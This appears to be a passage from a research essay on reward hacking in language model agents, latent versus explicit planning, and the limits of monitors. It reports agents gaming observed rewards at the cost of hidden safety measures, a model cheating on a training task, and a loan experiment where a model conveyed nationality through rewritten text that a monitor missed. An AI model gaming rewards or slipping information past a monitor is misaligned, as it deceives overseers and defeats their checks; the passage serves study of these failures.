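Agents can exploit a faulty reward even before anyone trains them on it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) turned classic safety tests for reinforcement learning into text-based tasks. Each task has a reward that the agent observes and a hidden measure of whether it behaved safely. Mid-sized and frontier models earned high observed rewards while doing worse on the hidden measure. In models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, reinforcement learning widened the gap because the models were competent enough to settle on a rewarding strategy before they had tried a safer one. Assigning credit more finely didn't solve the problem. This fits the limits of MONA, since shortening the horizon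 can't fix a reward that is wrong at the step where the agent receives it.

Developers have seen related behaviour in their own systems, such as when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task. Apart from the descriptions of the model's hidden states, which can be wrong, such an episode mainly adds evidence that a model trained on outcomes chooses actions for their effects.

Staying on course through a long task doesn't by itself show latent planning, because an agent can rely on the text in its input. It writes out its reasoning, issues a command, reads the result and then receives the whole record as input for the next step. If its instructions ask it to make a program pass its tests, that goal is in its input at every token. It can read a failing test, change the relevant line and run the tests again, choosing each action from the text so far. An agent whose hidden states never prepared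 more than a few words ahead could work this way for hours.

Persistence is good evidence of a goal. If an agent finds another route to the same result after someone blocks the first, its actions depend on the result. To show that the plan is latent, researchers would have to find a later action represented in a hidden state before the agent had written anything about it, then change that representation and see a different action follow. They could also delete the agent's notes halfway through a task. If it carried on with a plan it could no longer read and couldn't work out again from the files and its instructions, the plan must have survived in some other form.

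The loan experiment shows why a monitor needs to consider more than latent and explicit planning. The model had only the rewritten application when it made its decision, so the information about nationality must have reached it through the text. The monitor had read the same text and found nothing to penalise. The experiment doesn't show whether the model represented the coming decision while it wrote the summary, since reinforcement learning could also have taught it to choose that tone out of habit.
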